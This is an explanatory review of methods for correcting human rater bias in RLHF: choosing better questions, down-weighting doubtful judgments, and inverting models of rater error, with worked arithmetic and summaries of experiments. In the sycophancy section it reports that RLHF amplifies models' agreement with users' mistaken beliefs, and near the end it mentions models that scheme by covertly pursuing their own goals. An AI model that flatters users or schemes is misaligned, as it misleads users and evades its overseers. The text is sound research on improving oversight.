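# Correcting for human bias in AI oversight: choosing questions, modelling raters and inverting models of human decisions

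## Why human judgments need correcting, and what inverting a model means

AI oversight means judging what AI systems produce, so that training can encourage good outputs and discourage bad ones. People supply much of that judgment, and many of their mistakes consistently favour the same kind of answer, such as a longer or more flattering one. A system trained on these judgments learns the bias too.

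Researchers have responded in two broad ways. Some avoid the judgments that are likely to be wrong, or give them less weight. Others model how people make mistakes, then use that model to work backwards from what people chose to what they wanted.

### How comparisons become a training signal

The standard way of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Next they show people, called raters, two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and fit a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, they have the language model generate many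 answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and AI models now write much of the feedback that once came from people. Still, Lambert reports that the leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and human judgment matters most when a program can't check the answer.

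A reward model differs from a reward function, which is any rule that scores how good each outcome is. In this field, the reward function usually means the person's own values, which must be inferred. The reward model only predicts what raters will pick. If raters always judged well by their own values, the difference would hardly matter.

Getting from picks to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

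P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that is better by 1 unit wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 units wins 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding 10 units to every answer's reward doesn't change them. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). For a single pair judged by many raters, the fitted gap r_A − r_B can be calculated directly as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who chose A.

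Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of a more general assumption, Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random when β is zero, and the person nearly always picks the best option when β is very large. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify this assumption on the grounds that, of all the patterns of choice with a given average reward, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average.

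The Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1. The scale must be fixed because β and the rewards enter the formula only as a product, so a reward gap of 1 at β = 1 produces the same choice probabilities as a gap of 0.5 at β = 2. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β requires a calibration reward to measure it against.

Ordinary RLHF already contains a human model, meaning an account of how a person's values, beliefs and biases produce their choices. It also inverts that model, by inferring from the choices the values that would have produced them. But in this model raters have no biases and make only random errors, which are more common when the options are close.

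### Noise, bias and what more data can do

Random slips are noise, and noise averages out over many judgments. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and it does not average out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how raters strained by their working conditions could bias preference data. Suppose that strained raters make a fifth of all judgments, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more comforting of two answers. If the answers are equally good, the overall share choosing the comforting one rises from 0.50 to 0.53 (0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03), and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to about 0.12. This shift does not depend on the number of raters. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that strain shifts real preference data this way, but the same arithmetic applies to any consistent bias.

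Shared working conditions make the estimate less precise but don't change the size of the shift. In another of their illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### A worked example

Raters compare two answers to a user's arithmetic question. One is a single correct line, and the other is four confident paragraphs that end in the wrong number. By the raters' own values, the correct answer is better by 1 unit, but the wrong answer's length makes it seem 1.5 units better than it is. They therefore choose the correct answer with probability σ(1 − 1.5) = σ(−0.5), or about 0.38.

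A standard fit converts 0.38 into a gap of −0.5 and ranks the wrong answer first. Adding raters makes this error more likely. A single rater gets the pair right 38% of the time, but a majority vote of three is right only 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 less than 1%. Without the length bias, a majority vote of three would be right 82% of the time and a majority vote of 101 almost always. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) uses Condorcet's jury theorem to make the general point that majority voting strengthens weakly good judgments but makes weakly bad ones worse.

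Tuning β does not help either, because at any positive β a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better option more than half the time, but these raters pick it 38% of the time.

Including the bias in the human model does help. If the developers know that raters add 1.5 units for length, they can write the chance of a correct choice as σ(true gap − 1.5), set it equal to 0.38, and solve for the true gap. This gives −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which is correct.

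The correction depends on the developers' estimate of the bias, which is 1.5 here. If they put it at 0.4, the corrected gap is −0.1 and the wrong answer still ranks first. Overestimating the bias can cause errors on pairs where the long answer really is better. The table gives the better answer's lead after correction, for the pair above and for a second pair in which the long answer is truly better by 1 unit. A negative number means that the wrong answer ranks first.

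| Length bias assumed | Short answer truly better by 1 | Long answer truly better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard fit) | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Any estimate between 0.5 and 2.5 puts both pairs in the right order, so the correction works even if the estimate is fairly inaccurate. Reward models in use seem to err in both directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school mathematics problems and reports that an older model scored wordy answers too high, while state-of-the-art models can overcorrect and penalise wordy answers.

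The size of the gap matters as well as its sign, because the last step of RLHF magnifies it. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, for drifting from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result, which implies that a reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δ/λ). With λ at 0.1, the half-unit advantage of the long wrong answer multiplies its odds by about 150.

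In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show the same amplification for a different bias, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so the result does not depend on noise. They also used real reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then generated several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

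### How realistic the example is

A length bias of 1.5 units is large, since it implies that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 82% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a milder skew for a related feature, list-style formatting. In 2,500 comparisons from a widely used preference dataset, when only one of the two answers used such formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. That is a lead of about 0.64 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and some of it may not be bias, since a list is sometimes the better answer.

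In a controlled test, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12. The reward models favoured them, with a correlation of +0.36, and scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. At least part of what looks like rater bias in a finished system therefore seems to arise when the network picks up a mild skew in its training data and exaggerates it, and a developer who measured only the raters would miss that part.

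Correcting a reward model's bias toward length can also strengthen other biases. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made them more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty. The researchers set this blunt penalty themselves instead of measuring it from raters, so the experiment doesn't test a well-calibrated correction. But features like length and confidence are correlated, and correcting for one can make the system rely more on the other.

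### Why raters answer wrongly

Irving and Askell give four reasons why human judgments need correcting. The most familiar is that people have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group. Irving and Askell expect direct questions to draw mostly on fast, intuitive judgment, whereas training needs a mixture of that and slower deliberation.

Raters may also lack knowledge. Judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Even a rater who knows enough may be unable to work out the answer in the time available, as with chess, Go or designing the best transit system for a city.

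Their last reason is that the right answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. In one community, it may be correct to return at least half. An experimenter could learn this by asking previous players how much the second player *should* return. Asking how much most players *do* return wouldn't reveal it, even if they answered accurately.

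In each case, they hold that there is still a right answer, roughly the one the person would give without these limitations (philosophers call this reflective equilibrium).

Only the first of the four is a bias in the everyday sense, but the others can turn into one. Raters who cannot check the arithmetic in an answer add noise if they guess, but they add bias if they go by how thorough the answer looks, because everyone who uses that shortcut errs in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues suggest that flattery enters the data through a similar mix of causes. Some raters may favour a supportive answer although they know better, while others share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. The researchers conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

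Raters' ignorance is likely to matter more as AI systems improve. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from the assumption that the system knows more about the task than the people rating it.

### Three responses, and what each one requires

The least ambitious response is to ask better questions. In the arithmetic example, developers could ask raters whether the final number is right instead of which answer they prefer, or trim both answers to the same length. This requires knowing where people go wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. In a later post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) explains that asking a question more often deals with noise, but dealing with bias requires asking a different question. He adds that the problem is harder when people are wrong on some small fraction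 of questions and nobody knows which.

Developers can instead keep the questions and discount suspect answers. For example, they might give less weight to comparisons in which the preferred response was much longer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar approach. They point out that using a single fixed β treats every judgment as equally reliable, and they report better reward learning from adjusting it, even when their detection of bias is imperfect. Discounting requires a way to tell which judgments are doubtful and roughly how doubtful they are, but not a theory of the error. However, it works by giving other evidence more influence, so if the only evidence about a pair is a set of judgments that are all biased the same way, discounting them won't correct the order.

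The most ambitious response is to model the error and invert it, as in the worked example. It is the only one of the three that gets information from the mistaken judgments themselves. In the example, 62% of the raters chose the wrong answer, but their choices still helped to recover the true gap of 1. This response also requires the most knowledge, because developers must know the direction of the bias, its size, and which judgments it affects.

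They cannot get all this from the choices alone. Raters would pick the short answer 38% of the time if the true gap were 1 and the length bias were 1.5, but also if the true gap were −0.5 and they had no bias and simply liked long answers. A formal proof shows that this difficulty is general. The 1.5 has to come from another source, such as known-answer questions, whose right answers the developers have established independently. If raters see pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in length, and they choose the longer one 82% of the time, the bias on those pairs is 1.5. Using that figure on questions where nobody knows the right answer assumes that raters have the same bias there.

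## Choosing questions that people judge well

Asking better questions avoids bias instead of correcting for it. Developers work out which questions, formats and working conditions lead people to answer reliably, and collect judgments only in those cases. They then rely on the trained system to generalize to all other cases.

Most of the experiments test whether changing the question or the conditions improves the judgments. Fewer test whether the learning carries over, although the method depends on that just as much.

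### Asking about one quality at a time

Raters asked for an overall preference must decide for themselves what matters and by how much. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this in medicine in *Preferred, Not Safer*. More than 736 clinicians compared pairs of AI answers to clinical questions without knowing which models wrote them. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on separate criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy.

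In about 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians' choices rarely contradicted their own ratings. They chose the answer they had rated less harmless in 4.0% of comparisons and the one they had rated less accurate in 2.1%. But the chosen answer was rated no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons and no better on accuracy in 39.0%. In 19.8% of comparisons, it had no advantage on any safety criterion.

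Nearly all of those cases are ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe is right to pick the clearer one, so the figures don't show that clinicians are biased. They do show that an overall preference often carries no information about safety, which a direct question would supply. A reward model trained only on the preferences would have to infer why each answer won. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

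### Wording the question and training the rater

If raters choose by a different rule from the one RLHF assumes, it learns the wrong rewards even when every rater judges carefully. The usual remedy is to model people's choices more accurately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead got people to answer the way RLHF assumes, without trying to change their values.

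People in these experiments compared short stretches of a vehicle's route across a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and the destination added 50. The researchers taught participants these values but hid them from the learning algorithm, so they could check the values it recovered.

The most common assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the higher score so far (its "partial return"). An alternative is that they prefer the stretch with less "regret", which is the amount by which a stretch lowers the best final score still possible. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from its destination. Route A drives three moves away and picks up a coin, while route B drives three moves closer. A has the higher score so far, −2 against −3. But A ends 13 moves from the destination and B only 7, so the best final score still possible is 35 for A and 40 for B. Someone who judges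 by regret picks B. An algorithm that assumes people judge by score so far would conclude that this person dislikes coins.

The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow one rule or the other. In the first, with about 40 people per group, they displayed the relevant number beside each route. In the second, with 10 per group, they taught people to calculate that number and gave them practice with feedback. In the third, with 9 per group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended rule.

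| Change | Intended rule | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question only | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
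| New question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number works well, but it requires already knowing the person's values, which outside an experiment are what we are trying to learn. Training is practical and had large effects for the score-so-far rule. Rewording is easy, but it moved answers by about 10 points in one case and not at all in the other. Untrained people were already closer to the regret rule, which left less room to push them toward it. The smaller effects are uncertain because the groups were small and the significance tests treat answers as independent, even though each person gave dozens.

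Better conformity usually led to better learned rewards, meaning that a vehicle trained on them drove near-optimally more often. The exception was training raters to judge by score so far in the same game, where the learned rewards did poorly even though the raters followed the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the choice of routes. Under the score-so-far rule, adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change any comparison between routes of equal length. Those comparisons therefore can't fully determine the rewards, even if raters answer exactly as intended, so the data must also include routes that end early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such routes improved the results.

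When asked how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, people trained on score so far also averaged only 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3 for those trained on regret. This may not matter if the algorithm knows which rule they are using. But the experiments tested whether people can be trained to apply a known rule, not whether similar training would remove a bias such as a preference for long answers.

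### Splitting up hard questions and allowing more time

When a question has no easy version, developers can try to break it into parts that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists this as one way to supervise research tasks that are hard to judge. Splitting questions by hand is laborious, so *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training an AI system to do it.

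Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a modest version of this idea in *Confirmation bias*, and it did not help. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, the freelancers made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of sub-questions written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation, the list might suggest looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options.

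The group with sub-questions got 73% right and the group without them 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so people would have done as well by accepting its answer every time. The sub-questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would point a non-expert in a useful direction. The study is therefore a weak test of decomposition in general, but it does give a reason to be cautious about letting the system under review decide what its reviewers look up.

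After the extra time for research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. This held even in a second wave of 39 people who earned a $15 bonus for most questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms two correct details in a wrong answer may come to trust the whole answer.

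That explanation is plausible, but everyone in the randomised groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of misleading material online. Another ten people had no AI help and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their results are a reason to run a comparison that hides the AI's answer from a random half of the raters.

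Recchia and colleagues also tested a simpler change, letting people read an AI model's arguments for both options. In this study, 192 people each answered four questions from similar fields while chatting with a model that was right on exactly three of the four. They spent about seven minutes on each question, and half of them could read the arguments first. Accuracy rose from roughly 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still below the model's own 75%. Seeing both arguments made no significant difference overall. It did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

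Oversight has to work on those questions. Each of the 192 people was given one of them, and only 72 (38%) answered correctly. Pooling votes would tend to lower that accuracy, as it did in the worked example. For 20 of the 72 correct answers, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. For another 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Raters would have fewer contradictions to notice if the model were more consistent.

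In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This would produce better results than either alone even if nobody judged the model's reasoning, but the advantage would shrink as models became able to answer whatever people can.

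Harder questions could also produce longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that this is how people behaved. And on a reading-comprehension task, conversation length made no difference. Still, the reanalysis weakens the 2022 result as evidence that people can evaluate a model that knows more than they do.

### Confidence and the option to abstain

Developers could also ask raters how sure they are and keep only the confident judgments, or let raters skip questions. UK AISI lists open questions about several such measures. It asks whether to compare confidence within one person's answers or between people, whether discussion before rating helps, and whether more time per judgment is worth having fewer judgments. It notes that the best policy would be to decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions and spend more time on those in between.

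The chat study suggests that people's confidence is some guide to whether they are right. People shifted toward the model's answer by 1.51 units of log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began undecided would therefore end up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one. A cut-off on confidence would remove some errors but leave many others.

Abstaining has a similar limit, because people skip only the questions they know they can't answer. A rater who mistakes length for thoroughness has no reason to abstain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let people reply "can't tell" and discarded those replies. Untrained people used the option 27 times in 500, compared with 3 times after training on score so far and 9 times after training on regret. So training made people more decisive, but the researchers did not test whether the option improved the remaining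 judgments.

### Giving unreliable judgments an easier job

If developers can't make the judgments reliable, they can change how they use them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) use comparisons to improve the example answers that a model learns to imitate, instead of training the model to produce whatever raters prefer.

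The researchers split the examples into two halves and train a model on each. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts in the half it did not see, so that it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorised. Raters compare the old and new answers. The new answer replaces the old one where raters prefer it, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 10 or 15% of the examples per round. The researchers then train a fresh model on the revised examples and repeat the process.

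To simulate unreliable supervision, they first had small language models write the examples and make the comparisons for larger ones. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Label refinement improved the larger model in all four set-ups. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, helped little and sometimes made the model worse. When comparisons are unreliable, this method needs a heavy penalty for drifting from the starting model, or it learns the raters' errors. But the starting model has already learned errors from the bad examples, and the same penalty stops it from unlearning them. Label refinement avoids this conflict by starting afresh each round.

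The researchers then repeated the experiment with people under time pressure, who had a minute or two to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again did better over two rounds. In one case, a writer had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of unmapped woodland, and a rater replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

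Raters still have to be right more often than not. Suppose the new answer is better on 100 prompts and the old one is better on another 100. Raters who are right 60% of the time would improve 60 answers and make 40 worse. With the length bias from the worked example, they would be right 38% of the time, improving 38 answers and making 62 worse. Ye and colleagues report that the human results looked most like their simulations with reliable comparisons, probably because people can compare everyday answers well even in a hurry. So the human study supports label refinement when the examples are poor and the comparisons are decent. It doesn't test comparisons with a strong shared bias, and the researchers didn't test forms of RLHF that use a separate reward model.

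### Finding the questions to avoid

Avoiding the questions that people judge badly requires knowing which ones they are. In the chat study, the researchers could identify the 192 failures because they already had the right answers. Without those answers, the raters' confidence would have been a poor guide. Avoiding these questions therefore requires a model of bias too, though a cruder one than inversion requires.

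It can be hard to find a wording that has the intended effect by intuition alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their wordings by proposing candidates and voting on them. The question they chose for the regret rule had no measurable effect. In a follow-up game with random teleporting, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes significantly shifted answers toward the regret rule instead. These researchers study how people express preferences, and they were working on a small game with known values. Anyone rewording questions about essays or medical advice will probably need to test the new wording on questions with known answers.

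The questions left out may also be the ones that matter most. In the clinical data, AI answers failed on accuracy in 24% of ratings for shorter cases and 39% for longer ones. Failure rates also differed by field, with 3.6% of answers failing on accuracy or harmlessness in reproductive health and 89.9% in the reading of heart tracings. A developer who kept to short, familiar cases because clinicians can judge them quickly would collect little feedback on the cases where the systems do worst.

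An average score can hide poor performance on rare cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Rare hazards contribute so little to the average that a model can improve its score by copying routine driving more closely while handling hazards worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose writing many separate requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark, and counting how many the system fails, so that better lane-keeping can't make up for a collision. This helps only if the requirements cover the hazards.

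### Whether learning on easy questions carries over

Even a perfect choice of questions leaves the system to handle the remaining questions without feedback. Ye and colleagues' simulations provide some encouraging evidence. In all four, a large model trained on a small model's faulty examples outperformed the small model on new problems. But it did much worse than the same large model trained on correct examples, so it had learned some of the errors.

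That experiment varies the quality of the examples, not their difficulty. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* cites two 2024 studies that bear on difficulty. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on simple examples stayed aligned on more complex ones. Shin and colleagues found that learning from a weaker supervisor depends on training examples that contain both easy and hard patterns. If the same holds for difficulty, a developer who removes every question with a hard part may also remove the examples that let the system generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

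People and models also often find different questions easy. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for mathematics questions with estimates based on the answers of 35 language models. The rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order. These ratings concern how hard a question is to solve, and how hard its answers are to judge may differ again. But an experiment that shows transfer from questions models find easy to questions they find hard isn't enough to show transfer from questions people can judge to questions they can't.

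Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose measuring transfer by drawing new requirements at random from the same population as the training ones, then comparing how badly a trained system misses its pass marks on each set. Their simplest guarantee needs 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements, with 1/ε test cases for each, to estimate the difference to within ε with probability 1 − δ. For a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95% confidence, this means 3,506 new requirements with 10 cases each, plus the same number of cases from the training requirements. A more elaborate method needs fewer cases.

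The guarantee covers only requirements from the population the developers sample. If they sample only requirements that people judge well, it doesn't cover the others. To include those, the developers need trustworthy scores for them. The researchers leave open when a system will generalise to requirements it hasn't encountered.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a demanding case in which developers train a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, then hope it can predict whether another model will scheme (covertly pursue its own goals) once in use. The paper gives two ways to justify this hope. Developers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the ability will transfer, or they could get better at evaluating the hard task itself, at least well enough to check a sample. The second option would require reliable judgments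 on some of the questions they had set out to avoid.

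## Giving less weight to judgments that look biased

Developers can't always avoid the questions that people judge badly. They can still collect those judgments and let them count for less when they fit the reward model. The usual way is to give each judgment i its own rationality parameter β, instead of using one β for everything:

P(A over B) = σ(β_i × (r_A − r_B))

A judgment with β_i close to zero is hardly evidence for either answer.

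### Adjusting for how well people can judge a question

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, tried to correct reward models that valued length and agreement with the user too much and factual correctness too little. They adjusted the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well a rater's feedback on each item is likely to match the rater's true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, their reward models valued factuality more than those trained by existing methods.

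Horter and colleagues describe this line of work as setting β by the difficulty of the judgment, using either a model's prediction or signs such as clicks and time spent. Time spent is an ambiguous sign, since the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. Other researchers fit one β per type of feedback.

To see how the adjustment can help, suppose raters make 400 comparisons, each between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. In 100 comparisons the mistake is easy to spot, and raters choose the correct answer 90 times. In the other 300 it is hard to spot, so raters mostly go by length and choose the correct answer only 90 times. Overall, raters choose the correct answer 180 times and the wrong one 220 times. A reward model that uses only length and correctness will learn to favour long wrong answers.

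If β is instead 1 for the easy questions and 0.2 for the hard ones, the choices of correct answers have a total β of 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 108, and the choices of wrong answers have 10 + 0.2 × 210 = 52. The reward model now learns to favour correct answers.

The total β on each side determines which answer ranks higher. During fitting, each judgment pushes the estimated rewards toward the chosen answer with strength β × σ(−β × lead), where the lead is how far ahead that answer already is. When the two answers are level, this strength is β/2, so the answer with the larger total moves ahead.

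This method depends on the reward model learning something from the easy questions that it can apply to the hard ones. It can't correct the raters' errors on a question using only their judgments on that question. If three of four raters choose the wrong answer and all four judgments have the same β, the wrong answer's total is three times the right answer's, whatever β is.

### Scoring the chosen answer

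Horter and colleagues avoid this problem by setting β according to the answer a rater chose. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a classic psychology experiment. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who answers correctly has given unusually good evidence, and a β based on the question alone would discount that answer along with the wrong ones.

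In their method, a language model estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it.

Take k = 10 and θ = 0.5, and suppose that three raters choose the biased answer, with D = 0.9, while one chooses the sound answer, with D = 0.2. Each biased label gets a β of σ(−4) = 0.018, and the sound label gets σ(3) = 0.953. If m is the sound answer's lead in reward, the fit minimises

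−3 log σ(−0.018m) − log σ(0.953m)

The minimum is at m ≈ 3.7, so the sound answer ranks first. With β = 1 for all four labels, the fit instead gives σ(m) = 1/4, so m = −ln 3 ≈ −1.1. The table shows other cases.

| How β is set | Each biased label | Sound label | Sound answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −11.0 |
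| From D, as above | 0.018 | 0.953 | +3.7 |
| From D, with the two scores swapped | 0.953 | 0.018 | −6.0 |

Lowering β for every label makes the fitted error larger, because a three-to-one majority among nearly random raters would imply a very large difference in quality. The correction depends on the difference in β between the labels. With the sound label at D = 0.2, the detector has to score the biased ones above about 0.58 for the fit to get the order right. If the detector confuses the two kinds of label, the result is worse than with no detector.

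### How well it worked on simulated raters

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. The small set has 205 questions covering eight biases, with 21 questions held out for testing. The large set has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with 2,900 held out. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the one a biased person would pick. They simulated biased raters instead of using human ones, creating three labels in favour of the biased answer for every one in favour of the correct answer.

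For the small set, the detector was GPT-5.2 Thinking, which gave the biased answer the higher score in 98% of pairs. For the large set, it was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model. The researchers asked it which of the two answers was more biased, presenting them in both orders because the order can affect the output. For some biases, it consistently chose the wrong answer. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify these cases and reversed the scores for them. After this correction, the detector was right on 82.2% of pairs.

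Twenty examples are enough to show whether a clearly good or clearly bad detector is right more often than wrong. A detector that is right 80% of the time would score below half on 20 examples less than 0.1% of the time. One that is right 55% of the time would score below half about a quarter of the time, but reversing it does little harm. The larger drawback is that the developers must know which bias each question might trigger and have 580 labelled examples, 20 for each of the 29 biases. They also need known answers to choose k and θ.

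For the large set, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so β falls from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5. For the small set, they used k = 100. At these settings, the method works almost like a filter that keeps some labels and drops the rest.

They fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a language model against it, and measured how often that model chose the correct answer.

| Model | Small set | Large set |
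|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | about 41% | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed or random β | 9–10% | about 1.8% |
| Trained with β set from D | 49.2% | 67.6% |

All four fixed values (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1) failed, as expected from the arithmetic above. The gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant on the small set, but it was on the large set, where a second language model also improved, from 45.8% to 60.0%. The benefit shrank as the labels got worse. The trained model scored 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one.

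The researchers also tried a β that depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias. On the small set this scored 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. All four labels on a question then have the same β, so the method still picks the biased answer. This result doesn't count against the method of Singhal and colleagues, which can draw on other questions that raters judge well. This experiment had no such questions, because most labels on every question were biased.

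### How much depends on the detector

The gains behind the 67.6% average varied greatly between biases. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the detector was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that accuracy on those four didn't fall, but the model trained with a fixed β scored only about 1.8% overall, so it had little room to do worse. The untrained model scored 42.4%, so for biases that the detector can't recognise, developers would probably do better not to train on the labels at all.

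They also added random errors to the detector's scores, lowering its accuracy from 83% to 57%. On average, the difference in β when the detector was right stayed larger than the difference when it was wrong, though the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. They conclude that the method tolerates a noisy detector, but they only recalculated β and did not retrain the model. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than a detector that always misses the same bias, as the split between biases shows.

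More basically, the experiment can't show that discounted human judgments are better than none, because the researchers didn't compare their method with a model trained directly on the detector's choices. They compared it only with fixed and random values of β. A detector that can identify the more biased of two answers has in effect already chosen between them, and on the large set its choice was correct 82.2% of the time. Human judgments might still help on questions where people have information the detector lacks. But the questions in this experiment have correct answers that careful reasoning can find, so they are a poor test of that advantage.

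### Can language models recognise what biases people?

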